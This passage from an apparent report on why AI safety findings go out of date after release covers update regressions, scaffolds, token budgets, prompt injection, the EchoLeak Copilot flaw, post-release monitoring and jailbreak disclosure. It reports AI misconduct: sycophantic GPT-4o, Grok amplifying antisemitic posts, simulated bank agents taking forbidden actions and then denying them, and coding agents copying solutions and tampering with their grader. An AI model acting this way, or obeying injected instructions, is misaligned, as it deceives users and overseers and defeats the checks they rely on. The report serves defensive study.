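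In Franco's study, the choice of judge changed how the three Claude models ranked on safety. Five AI judges looked at the same suspected successes, and the strictest confirmed 20.0% of them while the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. If one or two votes are enough to confirm a success, Opus 4.8 is the least safe model. If at least three judges must agree, Fable 5.1 is. A developer that replaces its judge between releases could therefore report a regression when the model's behaviour has not changed, or miss a real one. It can avoid this by regrading saved answers from the old version with the new judge.

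### Reasoning switched on or off

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user or company can often turn this on or off. Reasoning first might make a model safer by giving it more time to notice that a request is harmful. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested this on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They sent each model harmful requests with reasoning off and then on, without changing its weights, and an AI judge labelled the final answers.

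| Size of Qwen3, in billions of parameters | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Unsafe answers became more common at every model size, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the result for the largest model could be due to chance (p = 0.0535). When the judge also counted harmful material in the written reasoning, the increase was larger, at 5.2 to 13.4 points, and very unlikely to be due to chance at any size. Open models like Qwen3 usually show their reasoning, so users can see harmful material there even when the final answer is a refusal.

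All four models are small, so larger ones may behave differently, and Latif and colleagues collected only one answer per request. They also cite earlier work in which training models to reason about safety rules made them safer. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on what the model has learned to reason about. A safety test run with reasoning off doesn't establish how the model behaves with reasoning on.

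The same study followed the open model OLMo 3 through its training and found that the last version was not always the safest. In the branch without long reasoning, the share of unsafe answers on one test rose from 4.8% after the first stage of training on example conversations to 9.8% in the final version. Developers that test a snapshot saved during training, as Anthropic did for some of its capability tests, therefore need to repeat the safety tests on the version they release.

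### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in a way that made it sycophantic, or too eager to agree with users and please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

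The update combined several training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's update did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But users' approval is poor evidence against sycophancy, because people often enjoy being agreed with. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update.

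OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for four to five days, but it had its original system prompt for only part of that time.

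Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unreliable personality, even if the user trials went well. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It had not actively announced the April update, because it expected users to notice little difference, but it promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

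### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories in public replies, without any reported change to its weights. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, accidentally restored old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that the update made Grok draw on and amplify existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

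The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's account on X, although people could still talk to the chatbot privately. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. xAI's explanation fits Redwood Research's view that the "MechaHitler" behaviour spread during deployment, because if Grok was drawing on existing posts, some may have been its own or replies to it.

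xAI does not appear to have said publicly which tests, if any, the July 7 update had passed. US lawmakers asked about the company's testing of two other updates, on May 14 and July 4, in the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). After the May update, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without a review. The lawmakers wanted to know what checks it had actually introduced. A review of direct edits to the prompt might not have caught the July fault anyway, since the old instructions came back through a change to other code.

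### Testing an update before using it

A company that builds on another company's model can look for such faults with regression testing, running the same tests on the old and new versions and comparing the results. Chishti and colleagues suggest that it first write down what its product must do. A company that uses a model to write software might require that at least 95% of database programs pass their tests, that every output has the right format, and that no program has a known security flaw. It then groups the test prompts by risk, so that a good score for working code can't make up for a security failure. If any group misses its target, someone reviews the update before the company adopts it.

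Chishti and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Code for logins and databases was mostly stable across versions, while tasks that required a strict data format often broke. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 on one day and failed a security test the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed something without announcing it, but chance could also explain the result. If an unchanged model gets a task wrong in one run out of ten, and a tester runs the task three times a day, there is a 40% chance that exactly one of two days will have errors.

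Larger tests reduce this problem, but they must be very large to detect changes in the rate of rare failures. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has doubled, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs about 200 prompts per version if the old rate was 10%, about 2,300 if it was 1%, and about 23,500 if it was 0.1%. Using the same prompts for both versions can reduce the number of prompts needed, because a prompt that gives the same result on both is not evidence of a change.

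A regression test also covers only the failures somebody thought of. OpenAI missed sycophancy because it wasn't measuring it, even though it had far more data than most of its customers. A company can hold back an update only if its provider lets it choose when to switch. If the provider redirects the model name or edits a hidden filter, the company's tests can detect the change only after its customers have started using the new version.

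### Limits on how far an update can go

Developers control the weights, so they can limit how far an update moves them. A simple method is to pull the weights back towards their starting values during training. Latif and colleagues used this method when giving extra safety training to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, but only to 13.8% when they ran the same training without the pull. The model's score on a mathematics test hardly changed. However, the method does not guarantee that an update will preserve any particular behaviour.

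Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed a method that does give a guarantee. They look for a region T around the current weights in which every possible set of weights θ′ satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here φ measures how badly the model does on an input x with correct answer y, E is the average over the inputs the model is expected to receive, and δ is the highest average the developer will accept. For example, φ could be the error rate on a task the model has already learned.

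To find the region, the method gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. It then carries these limits through the network layer by layer to calculate the worst output that any weights within them could produce. It widens the limits as far as it can while keeping the worst case acceptable. If later training moves a weight past a limit, the method resets the weight to that limit. For example, if a weight of 0.50 has limits of 0.45 and 0.60 and an update moves it to 0.70, the method sets it to 0.60. The guarantee holds whatever data the developer used for the update, even if someone had tampered with it.

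Developers can test only a sample of inputs, so they need a safety margin. If φ lies between 0 and 1 and the developer accepts a probability β that the guarantee is wrong, one version of the margin for N test inputs is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 1,000 inputs and β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate below 10%, the worst-case error rate on the test inputs must be 6.1% or less. Guaranteeing an error rate below 0.1% with this formula would take about 1.5 million inputs, even if the worst-case error rate on them were zero.

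Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers and on classifiers for hate speech and product reviews. The calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic as networks get deeper and wider. The limits on the early layers can also become so tight that those layers effectively stop learning. Nobody seems to have produced a useful guarantee of this kind for a model as large as a leading chatbot.

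Even a guarantee that worked at that size would cover only the behaviour the developer had chosen to measure, on inputs like those in the test. It would not have stopped GPT-4o from becoming sycophantic unless OpenAI already had a good measure of sycophancy. It also would not cover changes to a filter, a reasoning mode or a system prompt. xAI said that old instructions caused Grok's failure. If so, limits on the model's weights would not have prevented it.

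## New tools, data sources and agent software

A company can also change a system by connecting an unchanged model to something new, as the customer-service company did in July when it gave its assistant access to customers' email. The assistant could then search a mailbox and send messages, so the company could no longer claim that the assistant was unable to leak a customer's correspondence. The assistant also now read messages from strangers. The March tests had used requests typed by customers, so they gave little evidence about how the model would treat instructions in somebody else's email.

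### What a better scaffold adds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much ability a test can miss when the scaffold is weak. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model by rewriting the model's instructions, giving it better access to tools and changing how it handled long tasks. The model's score on AISI's hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that the original used. At that rate, work that once cost an attacker $1,000 in model use would cost about $130. A better scaffold can therefore make a finding that misuse is too expensive to be worthwhile go out of date, as well as a finding that misuse is impossible.

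AISI also used SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, to track the gap between the strongest model in a minimal scaffold and the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outsiders. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later began to narrow, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or nobody had yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

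Recent results suggest that the performance gap between scaffolds has narrowed for software work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on software tasks, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two elaborate commercial scaffolds with METR's simpler ones and found no significant difference in the length of tasks the models could complete. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

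Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold (or "harness") often matters more than the choice between leading models. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on one coding benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on another benchmark in a scaffold designed for software work, but only 34% in a general-purpose one. These results are easier to reconcile with METR's if most of the loss comes from bad scaffolds. An unsuitable scaffold can halve a model's score, while switching between good scaffolds usually matters much less. A finding that a model can't do something therefore stays accurate for longer if the testers used a good scaffold.

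*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score. An earlier finding that the system cannot do a particular task may therefore no longer hold, even if its average score is stable. For example, if a system solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks with each of two scaffolds, but only 35 of those tasks are the same, an attacker who has both scaffolds can solve 65.

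### Larger budgets

The scaffold also limits how long a model can work on a task, and testers often set this limit low to save money. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical tests. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run with the larger budget cost around $10, which would deter few attackers.

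AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If B₀ is the budget used in the test, B is a larger budget, and g is the gain per doubling, the success rate s is

s(B) ≈ s(B₀) + g · log₂(B/B₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times as many tokens, or 4.6 doublings, so g, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 percentage points. If the developer required stronger safeguards at a success rate of 20%, the model would look safe in a test with 2 million tokens but, at that rate, would reach the threshold at about 14 million.

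A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, measured the same effect by estimating the longest hacking task a model could complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a token limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

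The effect varies between kinds of work. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks. Performance was still rising at the largest budgets, so the final scores are only a lower limit on what the models can do.

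### Agent software that keeps changing

A company may approve someone else's scaffold and then receive a different version through an automatic update. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, studied five open-source scaffolds for coding agents, which are models that carry out programming work in many steps. Each scaffold averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. One, Qwen Code, installed an update without user action.

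Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 bug-fixing tasks, always with the same model. The success rate did not significantly improve, and later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Every specific drop in quality they documented had passed the project's automatic checks. They measured bug fixing and token use rather than safety, but a company that relied on those checks would be just as likely to miss a loss of safety. It might also misidentify the cause, since users usually blamed the model when a scaffold update made their agent worse.

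In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) had four models handle customer requests at a simulated bank, running each in five scaffolds on the same 156 cases. Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed every action, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them all in its instructions. This change of scaffold took it from the most compliant of the four models to the least. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the scaffold made no detectable difference.

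The evidence that the effect differs between models is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). Huyut also cites a study by Gringras in which the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. The average effect may well be small, but a company runs a specific model in a specific scaffold, and its result could be far from the average.

Tests designed for chatbots can also miss what a model does with its tools. In 26% of the violations at Huyut's bank, the model took an action and then denied it in its message to the customer. A tester who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

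Some agents write new tools while in use, so nobody can test those tools before release. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents created tools for one task and reused them on another, and an AI judge rated 65.5% of the results unsafe on average. In about half of the unsafe cases, the tool itself was sound, but the agent used it without the necessary checks. For example, one agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data and later applied it to medical records without considering the stricter privacy rules, a problem that inspecting the tool would not have revealed.

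### Instructions hidden in data

Giving a model a new source of information also gives the people who write that information a way to influence the model. In prompt injection, a model reads instructions hidden in an email, web page or other material and follows them as if they came from its user.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because the scaffold joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into a single stream of text, and the model predicts what should come next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, so the NCSC thinks developers may never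 be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

An ordinary jailbreak comes from someone with an account, and the developer can limit that person's attempts or close the account. Prompt injection may come from someone who has never used the product and only needs to put text where the model will read it. The victim can be a user who only asked for a summary of the day's email. So a finding that a model resists jailbreaks from its users, even if correct, doesn't show that it resists instructions from third parties.

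### Safe tools that are unsafe together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one system access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. With all three, a stranger's text can cause the model to send a user's data to that stranger. If the model sees no outside text, the stranger has no way to instruct it. If it has no private data, a hidden instruction may distort its answer, but there is nothing private to steal. If it has no way to send information out, it may find private data but can't pass it on.

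An email connection can provide all three powers, because a mailbox holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send replies. The customer-service company added only one tool when it connected its assistant to email, but earlier tests of the assistant's answers about help pages had not covered this combination of powers.

More often, the powers come from separate tools. People connect tools from different suppliers through shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and each supplier can test only its own. Each added tool forms a new pair with every tool already connected, so n tools make n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

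| Tools connected | Tests of single tools | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |

If each test takes an hour, a tester can check 20 tools one at a time in half a working week, but needs almost five weeks to check every pair. Checking every group of three would take more than six months.

Developers can apply Willison's rule without testing every combination of tools. They only need to check whether each tool reads private data, reads untrusted text or sends information out, and then avoid giving one system all three abilities. For 20 tools, that takes 60 yes-or-no questions. This works because the rule addresses one known harm, data theft by a stranger, but it can miss other harms that come from combining tools.

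Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, tested one of those other harms. In one example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a recent search about non-compete agreements. Together, these facts suggest that the employee is looking for a new job, though none reveals much alone. The assistant includes that inference in the report to the employee's manager, even though nobody has attacked the assistant and every tool has worked as intended.

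Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 tasks of this kind and gave them to six models. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The second figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in offices, because the researchers designed each task so that the information needed to complete it would also support a sensitive conclusion. Testing tools in pairs would help little, since in three quarters of the tasks the conclusion depended on combining information from three, four or five tools.

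### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaws

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, can read a user's email, files and chat messages. In January 2025, the security company Aim Labs reported a prompt injection flaw in it, later named EchoLeak. An attacker could have used the flaw to extract sensitive data from the user's connected Microsoft services without the user clicking on anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 on the standard ten-point scale. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

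Willison (2025) reported on June 11 in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the fix had reached users, about five months after Aim Labs reported the vulnerability. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. But they had been exposed for those five months, and most could not have known it.

In the weeks before mid-June 2025, researchers reported flaws similar to EchoLeak in GitLab's coding assistant and in GitHub's official MCP connector, which provided all three of Willison's powers in a single tool. A year later, researchers demonstrated another flaw in Copilot. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, this one required the user to click a link and, like EchoLeak, could have exposed any data the user was allowed to see.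 Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own servers, and there were no reports of real attacks. The 2025 repair had evidently not justified a general finding that outsiders could no longer use Copilot to extract data.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

Many companies sell filters meant to recognise prompt injection. Willison doubts their value because the 95% detection rate that suppliers often claim counts as a failure in web security. A stronger reply from security engineers is that a model need not resist every manipulation if other software prevents it from doing anything dangerous.

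Natanzi and Tang recommend enforcing a rule outside the model wherever someone can state it precisely. An operator can give an assistant read-only access, a short list of approved addresses or a spending cap, and can require a person to approve anything irreversible. The model may propose a database command, but ordinary code decides whether to run it. Findings based on such limits should last longer than findings about the model's behaviour. For example, an assistant with no means of sending email still can't send it after a new jailbreak or model version appears.

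Huyut's simulated bank shows where limits enforced by code would help. The simulation never blocked a forbidden action. Its models cancelled 154 loans against the rules and paid 56 refunds after a 13-month limit, apparently because they often miscounted days. When a second copy of the model reviewed each action, violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases, but results on loan cancellations did not improve, probably because the reviewer made the same mistakes with dates. A few lines of conventional code could have counted the days correctly and blocked those actions. They would not have fixed the 60 cases in which a model failed to pass an old claim to a supervisor, because a limit can't make a model take an action it has omitted.

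Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tried hard limits on capable agents while repairing a coding benchmark. One leading model had copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those results held up. The researchers then cut off all network access except to the model's own server. This stopped agents from downloading solutions, but some then tampered with software on the machine that graded them, which could earn them credit for work they had not done. Dan and colleagues closed that gap by grading each answer on a clean copy of the machine.

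Limits help least when a harmful action needs the same access as a useful one. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes that Copilot was built to follow strict permission rules. Those rules controlled which files the assistant could open for each user, but they didn't verify that a request came from that user. An attacker could therefore use EchoLeak to exploit the user's own access. Willison observes that suppliers have usually fixed such flaws by closing the route through which the data left. This works however the attack is worded, but only on that route.

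In Qiao and colleagues' expense-report example, no simple permission rule would have separated the proper contents of the message from the improper ones, because the manager was supposed to receive the message and the assistant needed every tool it used. Telling the models to be careful raised their average score only from 20.4 to about 23.8, on a 100-point scale that combines finishing the task with keeping the secret. Special training raised the score by 16.2 points on a separate set of tasks.

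Strict limits also make an assistant less useful. The Record quotes an NCSC researcher who cited a proposed defence whose own author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports the engineers' reply for actions that a precise rule can forbid, provided the operator covers every route and accepts some loss of convenience. It gives much less support to the idea that permissions can make a general office assistant safe while it can still access everything its user can see.

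Operators can also remove limits on an AI system as easily as they add them. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed MCP connectors for finance and found that, between December 2024 and July 2025, new ones increasingly let AI systems carry out transactions instead of only reading data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which lets the program take many actions without first asking the user, the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. Safety findings that assumed a person would approve each of those actions no longer apply to users who keep the new default.

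## Finding out that a safety finding has lapsed

Anthropic knew the date on which it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so it could work out which earlier findings no longer covered those users. Most lapses have no known date. A provider may change a model without announcing it, or pupils may start asking an assistant questions that its old customers never asked, and the people responsible find out only if they collect evidence after release. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small companies, monitored their live AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse.

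The evidence can come from five places, none of which covers every kind of decay.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests, rerun on the live system | Changes to weights, filters or instructions, even unannounced ones | New attacks, new users and new uses |
| Freshly generated tests | Weaknesses that today's attack methods can find | Uses that the testers haven't thought of |
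| Samples of real use | Context drift and common new faults | Rare failures, and attackers who send few requests |
| Reports from users and researchers | New jailbreaks and harms that nobody predicted | Faults that users like or don't notice, and jailbreaks that their finders keep secret |
| Incident records | Harm in real conditions, including harm from combinations of tools | Near misses, and harm that nobody traced to the AI system |

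Testing that goes on through a system's life, on fresh inputs and on samples of real use, is known as continuous evaluation.

### Fixed tests and fresh ones

A fixed test, which uses the same prompts every time, is easy to rerun daily. If the score drops from 99% to 94% overnight, something has probably changed, whether or not the provider announced it. The test has to run on the whole product, because a test of the bare model can't detect a loosened filter. It also has to match what the system now does. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An operator can still run a chatbot test on an assistant that manages a mailbox, but it will cover only the assistant's answers, not the emails it sends.

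A fixed test also becomes less informative once developers train a model against it. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 test prompts, and fails equally often on similar requests in real use. The developer, whose job includes fixing known failures, trains the model on those 50 prompts until it passes them all, and this also removes a fifth of the similar failures elsewhere. The real failure rate has then fallen only from 5% to 4%, although the test shows no failures. Passing all 1,000 prompts would normally put the rate below 0.3%, but that rule applies only if the model has not seen the prompts before. Even if the developer keeps the prompts out of training, the score will overstate the model's safety if the developer builds 20 candidate versions and releases whichever does best on the test. A good score on an old test therefore gives little reassurance, though a falling score is still a warning.

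Evaluators can slow this down by holding prompts back. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the industry consortium MLCommons built its AILuminate safety test with reserve sets of prompts so it can rotate them. Prompts are harder to keep secret when the model is hosted, because evaluators normally send them to the developer's servers. Three Google DeepMind employees describe an arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, and they expect it to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

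Scores on a reserve set of prompts can't be compared directly with earlier scores on the old set, so testers should run both sets on the same model at least once. If the model fails 0.1% of the old prompts and 3% of the reserve ones, it has probably learned the old test. The reserve set could also be harder, which testers can check by running both sets on an older version of the model that trained on neither.

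Newly generated tests use prompts the model hasn't learned, and they can reveal new weaknesses. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that government researchers found new vulnerabilities and attack techniques in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But new tests cover only what their designers think of trying. For example, if nobody on the team imagines that people will ask a writing aid about their medication, the tests won't include it.

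### How long it takes to see a failure

Real use can reveal failures that testers didn't imagine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions.

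The developer of a public service can't read every reply, so it checks a random sample. If the true failure rate is p, it has to check about 3/p replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 replies, or six days' work for a team that checks 500 a day. The team would find its first failure after two days on average, but to be fairly sure of seeing one, it has to allow six.

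The judge, usually another AI model, will also miss some failures. If it detects only a fraction c of the failures it reads, the developer needs about 3/(cp) samples.

| True failure rate | Samples needed with a perfect judge | Delay at 500 a day | Delay if the judge catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days | 12 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 20 months | 3.3 years |
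| 1 in a million | 3 million | 16 years | 33 years |

GPT-5.4 misused its browser tool as a calculator about 21 times as often as OpenAI had predicted. A team checking 500 conversations a day with a perfect judge would need 17 days to have a 95% chance of seeing this fault at least once. If the fault occurred at the predicted rate, the team would need almost a year.

False alarms can delay detection much longer than missed failures do. Suppose the judge catches half of the real failures but also flags 1% of acceptable replies. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a team checking 500 replies a day gets about five false alarms daily and one correct alarm every four days. People can find the real failures by reading the flagged replies, about 20 false alarms for each one. If nobody reads them and the team only tracks the share of replies flagged, it has to detect a rise from 1% to 1.049%. The team needs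 about 260,000 replies, or 17 months of checking, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a 5% risk of concluding that the share rose when it hadn't.

One failure also doesn't prove that a finding has lapsed, unless the finding was that the system never fails. If the developer promised a failure rate below 0.1% and the rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the team has to count failures to detect the change. It could check 9,000 replies, which takes 18 days, and raise an alarm if 15 or more are failures. If every reply is judged correctly, this would catch the doubling about 79% of the time and give a false alarm about 4% of the time.

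A team can shorten the wait by sampling where failures are likely. In the earlier example of context drift, the model failed on 1% of sensitive requests. If the team uses all 500 daily checks on those requests, it can expect to see a failure on the first day. But it first has to identify the sensitive requests, and its definition of that category may not cover the kinds of requests people make months later.

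Random sampling is a poor way to catch attackers. If somebody sends 50 successful jailbreak requests to a service that handles a million requests a day, a random sample of 500 from that day has a 2.5% chance of including any. Some developers also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal of how the model reached its answer.

### Reports from users and researchers

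Users notice problems that no sample was designed to find, but they tend to report what annoys or alarms them. They may not report sycophancy if they enjoy it, and users in OpenAI's small trial seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. They also may not report bad advice, because someone who follows it may never learn that it was bad.

Independent researchers are a better source of new jailbreaks, provided they have somewhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they often don't. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an individual. They wrote in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all excluded jailbreaks from any programme they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal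 jailbreak to SpaceXAI's email address for problems with its models and received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic ran bounties for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. If the same jailbreak worked on a rival's model, it was unclear whether the researcher could warn the rival. These terms also make public safety findings harder to check, because when a developer states that it knows of no serious unfixed jailbreak, the people best placed to contradict it may have agreed not to.

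The developers also graded the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though confirming a serious jailbreak embarrasses the company. Gleave, who has personal contacts at several developers, found that they listened but still disputed how serious the findings were and set their own timetables for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers also stay silent because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them.

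Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, set up after the government's suspension order, has much more open terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay, and it covers only cyber misuse. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted with other companies could also reduce disputes over grading, but it too covers only cyberattacks.

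Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, they could mark a response as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it, and they got no acknowledgement. They also dispute that fixes must take long, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

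A report that a safeguard has failed is useful even when no repair is possible, because it shows the developer that a safeguard finding no longer holds. The developer can then restrict the model, warn customers or add the example to its detector's next round of training. Google has a point that one report may well not lead to a lasting fix, since OpenAI's 2023 safeguard stopped familiar jailbreak texts but let altered copies through. However, Anthropic had a filter against the Amazon technique within three weeks.

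Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports all year, grade them by one published standard and notify every affected developer at once. The researcher who reported a flaw could publish it after developers had a limited time to fix it. Software security has worked this way since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center in the United States began handling reports of software flaws. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's process. The tool is at an early stage and can't make a developer respond.

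The proposed clearinghouse would also publish how often jailbreaks appear, how serious they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. With these records, researchers could calculate a half-life for jailbreaks on recent models.

Incident records come later still, usually after somebody has been harmed or put at risk. But they can reveal a problem that an average hides, as Waymo's eleven construction-zone incidents did while its overall crash record still looked excellent. TRENDS Research describes the worldwide data on AI failures as incomplete and underreported, and some companies report incidents only where the law requires it. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore mean more failures, more users or just better reporting.

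### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to receive the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that point comes too late, because the developer may have been using the model internally for months, and is too narrow, because risk also depends on how well the developer monitors its models. The evaluation group METR had already designed the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically, whether or not a participating company had released anything.

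In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving evaluators longer access to their internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that METR staff had started to get "employee-like" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | What the company may withhold |
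|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, and staff in interviews | Its own conclusions | Any non-public information |
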